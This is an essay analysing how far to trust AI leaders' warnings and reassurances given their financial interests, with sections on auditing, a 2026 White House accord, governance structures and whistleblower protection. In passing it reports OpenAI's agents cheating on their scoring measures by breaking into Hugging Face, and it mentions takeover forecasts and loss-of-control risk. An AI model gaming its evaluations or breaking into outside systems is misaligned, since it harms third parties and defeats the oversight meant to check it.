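Lawmakers can rarely measure how much a company has influenced them, but they still have to decide whether to believe what it tells them. Two days after Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Elon Musk defended such warnings on a podcast. When many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, he said, "I think we should believe them". Legum (2026) quoted Musk in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* but called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back, though it did postpone a training run two months later. Musk judged the warning by who gave it, while Legum looked at what they did about it, and neither explained how much this should change anyone's mind.

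### When is an attack on motives a fallacy?

Rejecting an argument because of the arguer's situation is a fallacy that logic textbooks call circumstantial ad hominem. An example is "Amodei sells AI, so his case for compulsory testing is wrong." Suppose his case is that models can find flaws in software, that criminals will use them to do so, and that a test before release would catch the worst models. Readers can check each step themselves, and the steps would be just as strong if they came from someone with no financial interest in AI.

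The philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998) that attacks on a speaker are sometimes reasonable. He distinguished two kinds that people often confuse. In a circumstantial attack, a critic points out that a speaker's words conflict with her actions, as when someone warns against a race while trying to win it. In an attack for bias, the critic points out that she has something to gain. Walton thought either could fairly lower a speaker's credibility when listeners have to rely on her word, as a jury relies on a witness's. The attack becomes a fallacy when the critic treats it as a refutation instead of a reason to question the speaker more closely.

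AI leaders often mix arguments with claims that listeners must take partly on trust. Anyone can assess Amodei's argument that a company can't achieve much by stopping alone, so his shareholding hardly matters to it. His shareholding does matter to his prediction that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet, because that rests partly on experience with models that outsiders haven't seen. Opponents of regulation also mix the two. An investor who says that fixed costs hurt small companies most is making an argument, but if he adds that startups in his portfolio are already suffering, listeners have to trust him.

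### How much should an interest change a listener's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, can be used to calculate the discount. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that some danger is serious. She asks an expert with nothing at stake, who would warn her 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 10% of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, the danger is serious in 300, and the expert warns her in 270 of them. He also raises 70 false alarms in the other 700. So 270 of his 340 warnings are right, and after hearing one she should put the chance that the danger is serious at about 79%.

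Now suppose the expert profits from alarm and would warn 60% of the time even if the danger were not serious. He still gives 270 correct warnings but also 420 false ones, so her belief should rise only to about 39%.

The expert's interest removes most of the warning's value as evidence, but the legislator should still be somewhat more worried than before. Even if he would have warned her whatever the facts, her estimate of the risk would stay at 30%. People who say "he profits from fear, so there's nothing to fear" mistakenly treat his warning as evidence of safety, when his motive can at most make it worthless.

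Reassurance from an interested speaker should be discounted in the same way. If the disinterested expert tells the legislator not to worry, the legislator's belief that the danger is serious should fall from 30% to about 5%. An investor who profits when people aren't worried might reassure her, say, 98% of the time if the danger were not serious and 60% of the time if it were. His reassurance should lower her belief only to about 21%.

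| Speaker and statement | Chance of saying so if the danger is serious | Chance of saying so if it is not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert warns | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| Expert who profits from alarm warns | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Disinterested expert reassures | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| Investor who profits from calm reassures | 60% | 98% | 21% |
| Investor who profits from calm warns | 40% | 2% | 90% |

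These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any AI leader. The best guide would be a long record of warnings that outsiders could later check. Amodei's record is mixed. In February 2019 OpenAI, where he was a research director, held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of any. That was either a false alarm or a precaution that did little harm. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he wrote with Paul Christiano and others, warned that AI systems might cheat on the measures people use to score them. OpenAI's agents cheated in this way ten years later, when they broke into Hugging Face.

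Several weak warnings can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Two experts who profit from alarm would raise the legislator's belief to 49%, and five would raise it to about 76%. But if all five own shares in the same company, or learned their views from one another, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the fifth warning will add almost nothing.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

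Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. The further apart their interests are, the vaguer the message becomes, until the listener learns nothing from it. A developer and the public both want to avoid a biological attack, so a developer's warning about one carries some information even if it is cheap talk. They agree less about who should pay for prevention, so the remedy the developer proposes deserves a larger discount than its description of the danger.

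Courts give extra weight to people who speak against their own interest. American federal courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but when the speaker can't testify, they may admit a statement so damaging to her interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it. The reason is that, as the last row of the table shows, an investor who loses money by warning will rarely raise a false alarm, so his warning is more persuasive than the disinterested expert's.

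A frightening warning can attract both investors and regulators, so it is often hard to tell whether an AI leader is speaking against their own interest. Critics and defenders can each cite the effect that suits them. It is usually easier to establish what the speaker gave up.

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that an action distinguishes sincere people from insincere ones only if the insincere would find it harder to take. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 meets this condition well. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he stood to lose about $2 million in shares. A person who didn't believe his warnings would have had little reason to take that risk. Anthropic's delay of its next training run is a weaker signal, since its shares rose on the news.

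The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) falls between cheap talk and a costly signal. Its 1,171 signatories all worked for frontier AI companies and included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. They wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Many presumably owned shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. But signing alongside more than a thousand others is fairly safe, and they asked the government only to support work on tools for a slowdown.

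Umoh describes the employees' dilemma in the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, "exit" and "voice". Employees who leave can speak freely but lose the access and influence they would have kept by staying, so the most convincing witnesses become less useful over time. Kokotajlo showed his sincerity by leaving OpenAI, but he has not had an employee's view of its unreleased models since.

### Sincere people can still be biased

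Costly signals help identify liars, but an honest speaker may have misread the evidence in her own favour. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed experiments on this in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). In the main one, pairs of participants read the same documents from a real Texas lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, with one playing the injured motorcyclist and the other the driver he was suing. Each privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for being close, and then they tried to negotiate a settlement.

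Participants playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more than those playing the driver, in a case where the motorcyclist could win at most $100,000, even though honest guesses paid better. When participants learned their role before reading the documents, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with only 6% when they learned it afterwards. The bias apparently arose during the reading, because people who already knew their side gave more weight to the facts that helped it.

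Telling participants about the bias did not eliminate it. They expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. But asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the failures from 35% to 4%.

Nobody can apply those percentages from a mock lawsuit to an AI company. The order of events is similar, though, because most people at a frontier developer had joined it and received shares before they saw the evidence about its latest models. The belief that suits them best is that AI is dangerous and that careful people like themselves should therefore build it. A technology investor would be equally comfortable believing that AI will be powerful enough to earn trillions but never powerful enough to need a licence. Honest people could hold either belief, and either could be true.

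### Is AI safety a corporate plot?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (15 October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who has written about AI risk for more than a decade, disputed the charge that AI leaders were inventing or exaggerating danger for profit. He called three versions of the charge "clearly false": that the warnings are advertising, that they distract from present harms, and that they are a bid for regulatory capture. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

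He relied mainly on a 2024 survey for the experts' views. It covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented work at large AI conferences. He reported that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and that 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

The same survey's previous round suggests caution about the "over half" figure. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question described the outcome. For the wording that Alexander quotes, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 answers with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so at least half of those respondents put the chance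 at 5% or less. Either researchers became much more worried within a year, or the "over half" comes from one of the survey's other wordings. Even 5% is an alarming estimate for people to give about their own field, and most of them had no AI company to promote.

Worried researchers may also have been more willing to take part. In 2023 the organisers invited about 20,000 people, and roughly one in seven responded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI researchers' association, declined because many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias by comparing response rates across groups, but that can't show whether the worried members of each group responded more often. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author says part of the distrust arose because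 an earlier description of her methods was too short.

Researchers appear much less worried in a larger survey that asked a different question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 to name their single biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named problems of alignment and control. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%. In the same survey, 87% said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

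The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which she thinks is certain. But the answers count against Alexander's "just as concerned" claim, since AI leaders talk about extinction far more than most researchers would choose to. O'Donovan and colleagues have preferences too, because they want policymakers to concentrate on social harms instead of speculative ones. Their sample may be no more representative than the other. They report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who began the survey, but they analysed answers from only 4.3% of the people they invited.

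Both surveys are more than two years old, and Alexander guesses that concern has grown since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That supports Alexander's guess, although a researcher can want a slowdown without expecting extinction.

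*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) directly compared the concerns of insiders and outsiders by asking both groups the same questions, in 25 interviews in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 researchers considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than frontier-company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample was small, and ten participants came through professional contacts and recommendations, some of them from a training programme for safety researchers.

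The insiders may be more worried because they have seen better models, or because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to apply for jobs at frontier companies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned, which could likewise be because studying the subject makes people worry or because worried people are more likely to study it.

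Alexander also names prominent individuals. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and put the chance of destruction between 10% and 50%. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, also became a campaigner in 2023. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

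These people have less to gain from alarm than Amodei does, but some of them are not independent sources. Christiano worked with Amodei on OpenAI's safety team and was later a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Alexander cites Kokotajlo as another independent voice, but they were co-authors of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of an AI takeover. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are much stronger evidence because the two built their careers largely outside this circle.

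Alexander treats the third winner of that Turing Award less even-handedly. He notes in brackets that Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. But LeCun dismissed fears of extinction years before he had that company, although he was working for Meta at the time. If Amodei's early fear of AI clears him of having invented it, the same reasoning applies to LeCun's lack of concern.

### What Amodei said before he had a company

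Alexander's best evidence is about the leaders' past. On 27 October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others on how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. In July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate.

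That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body. According to *The New Yorker*, Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

Amodei's plan of September 2026, with its common standards and international agreements, closely resembles what Hedley proposed nine years earlier, so Amodei is very unlikely to have made it up to sell shares. Altman and Musk had also said they feared AI before they founded OpenAI.

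But believing in the danger early doesn't show that a person judged it correctly. People who expected AI to become enormously powerful had reason both to fear it and to start a company. If they overestimated its power, they would have overestimated both the danger and the commercial opportunity, long before anyone paid them. A belief from 2013 also doesn't explain why someone prefers a particular revenue threshold or testing agency in 2026.

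Alexander's claim that a plot would be foolish is a persuasive objection to the idea that the whole industry planned the warnings, since telling the public that a product might kill everyone is a strange way to avoid regulation. But companies do adopt foolish strategies, and warnings that hurt the industry can help one company in it. A developer with a reputation for caution may find it easier to hire worried researchers and win cautious customers. This advantage doesn't require a conspiracy, and the executives who benefit from it may sincerely believe their warnings.

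Alexander is therefore right that nobody invented the fear of extinction as a sales pitch. But "clearly false" is too strong a verdict on the charge of regulatory capture, because a sincere person can still propose a rule that helps her own business and harms the public. Gavin Baker objects to the effects of safety proposals without accusing anyone of faking the fear, as does Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026). Readers can judge those effects only by examining the proposals.

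### Can a belief in danger justify racing?

A sincere fear of AI can also lead people to build it faster. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticises the view that safety-minded developers must stop immediately, which he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). He would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. If governments can't agree on one, his backup, Plan C, is for the careful companies to get as far ahead as possible, then stop together for as long as their lead lasts. They would use their most advanced systems for safety research during that time and release a superintelligence just before less careful rivals catch up.

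Vitalik Buterin, the cryptocurrency founder and AI safety donor, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C and an openly nationalistic call for American dominance in AI amounted to "basically the exact same thing". In both, people reason that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they should build it before the bad guys do. Buterin's comparison leaves out the joint pause at the end of Plan C, which is the whole purpose of getting ahead. But until that pause begins, a company following Plan C behaves just like one that wants to win for the money, so outsiders can't tell from its behaviour which it is, and its employees may not be sure themselves.

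Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to make something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. He also notes that he and Alexander both support a global pause, so their practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. Alexander's reason might be good enough if careful companies would use their lead for safety. But that prediction is about how people will behave when they have the most to lose by stopping, and it comes partly from people who would profit from continuing, so it deserves a larger discount than their warnings about the technology.

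### Questions to ask about any warning or reassurance

The same questions apply whether a speaker wants regulation or opposes it.

- Can anyone check the reasoning without trusting her? If so, her finances hardly matter.
- Which exact belief would pay her? A closed-model developer may gain from fear of open-weight models and lose from fear of its own. An investor may gain from calm about new models and from alarm about China.
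- How likely would she be to say this if it were false? It helps to estimate the same number for an opponent with as much at stake, because people are usually harsher on the other side.
- What has she given up, and could she have got the same publicity for less?
- Did she believe it before she had the stake? If she has changed her mind since, did new evidence come first, or a new commercial interest?
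- Who agrees with her without sharing her interest, and did they reach their conclusion separately?
- Who would pay for the remedy she proposes? Good evidence of danger is a reason to do something, but not necessarily what she suggests.
- Which weaknesses in her own case does she admit? Amodei conceded that China would pull ahead if democracies slowed down too much. An opponent of testing could make a similar concession by describing the accident that would change his mind.

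## Which safeguards reduce these conflicts of interest?

Safeguards are meant to protect an adviser's judgement, because a listener who discounts a warning from someone with money at stake still lacks the accurate judgement she needed. They require the adviser to disclose her interest or give it up, or they transfer the decision to someone with no such interest. Most of the good evidence about these safeguards comes from outside AI.

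### Disclosure

Disclosure is popular because it takes little effort and lets the expert go on advising. Listeners who know about an interest are supposed to allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed how much money was in jars of coins they had seen briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received advice from another student who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The researchers told only some of the students advised by the second group about this incentive.

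| Average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Student's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |

Advisers who disclosed their conflict gave the most inflated advice. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by $2.67 more, but the advice was $4.00 higher, so they still guessed higher than students who didn't know. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

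Unlike a student in the coin-jar experiment, a chief executive testifying to senators has a reputation to protect, and the senators can question his competitors. Later experiments also found ways to make disclosure work better. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that people felt pressure to follow an adviser who had just disclosed a conflict to them, but felt less pressure when they learned of the conflict from someone else or could decide in private. In 2014, Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict did so more often when they would otherwise have to disclose it. A public register of witnesses' investments that legislative staff could read before a hearing would therefore probably do more good than disclosure during testimony.

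An accurate disclosure can still mislead if it is incomplete. In May 2023 Sam Altman told senators that he had no equity in OpenAI, which made him sound unusually disinterested. A year later *The Wall Street Journal* estimated his other investments at $2.8 billion or more and found that a growing number of those companies did business with OpenAI.

### Recusal and divestment

Officials can stay out of decisions that affect their investments, or they can sell the investments. Staying out works well for someone who owns shares in one AI company and can leave decisions about it to a colleague. Sacks needed waivers because, as a White House adviser on AI with hundreds of technology holdings, he would otherwise have had to stay out of most of his work. The criminal ban on taking part in such decisions covers rules aimed at a particular industry, but not policies broad enough to affect a large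 and varied group.

Selling the investments suits such a job better. Federal law lets officials who sell assets to avoid a conflict postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest the money in Treasury securities or diversified funds. Special government employees don't qualify, and Sacks was one, so he had some reason to complain about the expense of selling. Congress could extend the tax relief to these employees and require them to sell in return.

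There is some evidence that officials' investments influence their decisions. Ahmed Tahoun and Laurence van Lent found that members of Congress who had more money invested in financial companies were more likely to vote for the 2008 bank rescue. This doesn't prove that the investments changed any votes, because a politician who admires banks may both buy their shares and want to save them.

Officials who sell their shares can still favor companies they hope to work for later. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. A waiting period before officials can join a company they dealt with reduces this temptation. But a long waiting period would discourage AI researchers from entering government, since few other employers pay them as well as frontier developers do.

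### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to be audited yearly by an outside firm. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

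Researchers left 240 factories under the old rules. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the factories, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

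The state already licensed these auditors and limited how many factories each could take on, but this had not kept them honest. The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced nearly all of them together. It also relied on engineers being able to measure a chimney's smoke again and compare the number with a legal limit. AI lacks an equivalent check, and two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model would resist human control.

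American company accounts are a closer match, since judging them also takes expertise. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Companies still pay their own auditors. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The inspectors choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

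### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

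1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

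The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. It had no deadlines at first, but on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) reports a weaker commitment for the boards, whose committees "will aim" to meet by the same January date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026).

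Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on these dates. He used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the accord resembles the American system for company accounts, in which an outside auditor reports to an independent committee of the board. But the accord leaves out that system's public inspectors, who check the auditors.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | The accord |
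|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | The researchers, at random | The AI company |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | The AI company |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | Rarely anyone | Independent engineers | Nobody outside the company |
| Who sets the standard? | The state | The state | The AI companies |

On the first three questions the accord is close to the system that failed in Gujarat, and on the fourth it is weaker. In Brookings' *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, the former telecommunications regulator Tom Wheeler similarly complains that AI companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

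Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) says the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An evaluator might test only what the company wanted tested, or might have helped design the controls it was judging. She recommends that auditors disclose their business ties before they start, publish their methods and what they left out, and submit to outside review. Formal accreditation would favour firms like hers over small research groups, but her criticisms are still correct.

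The accord is still better than no audit. An auditor gives employees someone outside management to report concerns to, and a board that has received a bad report can't later claim it didn't know about the problems. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) is more favorable to the accord than Brookings is, though its title adds that questions remain unanswered.

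The six companies could adopt most of the Gujarat system without waiting for Congress. They could pay into a common fund, let someone else assign the evaluators by lot, and pay a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests. They have already agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The main obstacle would be the shortage of evaluators, because a lottery among three or four organisations, some with ties to the companies, wouldn't be very random. The cost would be tiny beside what the companies spend on training, so they would have trouble explaining a refusal to do even this.

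### An industry regulator or competing private ones?

Hassabis has proposed a testing body modelled on FINRA, the regulator of American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, but they can't switch to a more lenient competitor, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve its rules. Its board has more representatives of the public than of the industry.

FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, shows how such a body can fail. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. The commission censured the NASD in 1996 for failing to police its members, and the NASD gave the public more seats and separated its regulators from its stock market. Christie and Schultz could expose the problem because the prices were public. A testing body for AI would need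 to publish enough of its results for outsiders to expose similar problems, while withholding details that would help an attacker.

An AI version of FINRA would also have far fewer members. FINRA has more than 3,000 firms, and even the biggest can't easily threaten its survival by leaving. If five developers paid most of an AI regulator's budget, each would have significant influence over it. Hassabis would put independent experts on the board, but their independence would depend partly on who selected them. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about climate standards, recommends keeping industry out of choosing the non-industry members, and publishing who gives money, how much and on what conditions. Federal oversight would also help, as long as the overseers could reject the body's tests and set stricter ones.

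Private regulators could also compete with one another. In 2019, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set safety goals, license private regulators, and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, under which a developer certified by a licensed body would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball wants several bodies because nobody yet knows which approach works, and he thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He would have them certify whole companies rather than individual models, since developers now change their models almost weekly.

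Competition between Ball's private bodies would encourage experiments, and the capture of one would not corrupt the whole system. But they would compete partly on cost and on how they verify compliance, so a developer looking for a cheap, quick certificate may end up with a lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, among them government supervision, but Gujarat's licensed auditors were supervised too. Repeating some of a body's tests, and withdrawing its licence if it passed dangerous models, would be more reliable than approving it once.

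The legal protection is a large concession, because lawsuits are one of the few checks that developers can't design for themselves. The injured person chooses whether to sue, and a court decides the case. Ball wrote the paper before he joined OpenAI, so the company's interest in fewer lawsuits doesn't explain his view. If legislators accept the bargain, they should at least make the protection depend on an evaluator the developer did not choose.

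### Public expertise and independent money

Officials who can't test a model themselves have to trust someone who can, so Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society. They also recommend non-industry funding for AI research and policy work, stricter transparency and ethics rules, more access to policymaking for civil society, and procedural safeguards. They cite a figure showing that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in 2023.

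The best evidence that the source of funding matters comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Companies' choice of which products to test may explain some of the difference, but the reviewers could not explain it by ordinary measures of study quality.

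Government funding removes the commercial interest but can bring a political one. The federal testing body that OpenAI wanted to evaluate frontier models is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic that year, so a developer could reasonably worry that its test results might depend on the company's politics. A fixed term for the centre's director and a multi-year budget would protect its staff better, though Congress can cancel both.

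Secrecy makes either kind of influence harder to detect. In September 2026, advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the August framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the government should develop the framework openly. Brad Carson led ARI before he co-founded the Public First network, which Anthropic helps to fund. However, Anthropic attended the August meeting, so it would gain little from publication.

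The philosopher Thomas Metcalf is more pessimistic. In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), he argued that AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to capture and that the existing remedies fall short. The difficulty is that legislators who depend on companies for information would have to vote for the independent experts, and officials who hope for industry jobs would have to write the rules about those jobs. In *AI Policy for Whom?* (2025), Ericson, Carli and colleagues go further and argue that governance must confront capitalist interests instead of accommodating them, through democratic control of the technology. That could remove shareholders' influence, but the officials who took control would have their own interests, as Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic showed.

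Daniel Carpenter and David Moss were more hopeful in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection of studies of American agencies. They found that capture is usually partial and that institutions can limit it. Many American states, for example, pay a public advocate to represent households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. A similar advocate could represent the public before an AI regulator, with the right to see test results and challenge decisions in court. Metcalf is probably right that no available remedy would be sufficient, but Gujarat's reform was well worth having even though it didn't end false reports.

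### Public-benefit companies and their owners

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to build a safeguard into their corporate structure by organizing as public benefit corporations under Delaware law, but hardly anyone can make their directors put the mission ahead of profit. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty to the mission. For a listed company, that means 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public harmed by a model could not bring such a case.

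There is no publicly known case of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust overruling management on safety. The company has given up money by refusing the Pentagon's terms and postponing its next training run, but its executives made and defended those decisions themselves. The decisions are evidence of what the executives wanted, and don't show whether the trust would work as a safeguard if the executives wanted something else.

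The voting power of Anthropic's founders could protect the company from outside shareholders who care only about profit. The craft marketplace Etsy had no such protection. In 2017, two years after Etsy went public, activist investors demanded higher profits, the board replaced the chief executive, and the company gave up its certification as a socially responsible business. But the founders' voting power also makes it harder for anyone to restrain them.

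OpenAI is the one frontier developer whose non-profit board openly defied its investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees were then about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The board didn't present the dismissal as a dispute about safety, so the case is an imperfect test of this safeguard, but it showed that a board with full legal control may be unable to exercise it when the staff and the main investor can leave.

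The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of OpenAI when the company reorganised in October 2025. It appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control but changed its mind after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They also obtained a promise that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. Officials outside the company therefore did more to preserve this safeguard than the company's own charter had. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which weakens the safeguard. The foundation also received about 26% of the company's shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, so its charitable work depends on the success of the business it supervises.

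### Employees who speak out

Employees often know about a danger before any auditor does. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, left under pressure or lost responsibilities.

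A share of the fine would be too small to persuade many AI researchers to report violations. Even 30% of the largest fine under California's SB 53 would be $300,000, far less than Daniel Kokotajlo risked to keep his right to criticise OpenAI. Protection from dismissal is worth more to someone in that position.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a case that showed how hard such protection is to write. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

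Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, the evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers, Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can be monitored, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

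Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the three shared. A company that holds dangerous technical secrets needs rules about them, and safety researchers can break those rules. But OpenAI also had an interest in controlling what METR learned, and it has published nothing that would let others judge whether the rules were clear. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the three addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two other advisory groups. Those bodies could review the evidence in confidence and publish a finding.

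The researchers also warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That fear would weaken outside auditing even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissal, because evaluators learn much of what they know from talking to staff. OpenAI had promised only weeks earlier to let evaluators work inside the company. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients. Legislators could add evaluators that a developer has engaged, and companies could meanwhile put in writing, in advance, what employees may tell evaluators.

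### Consumer-protection law

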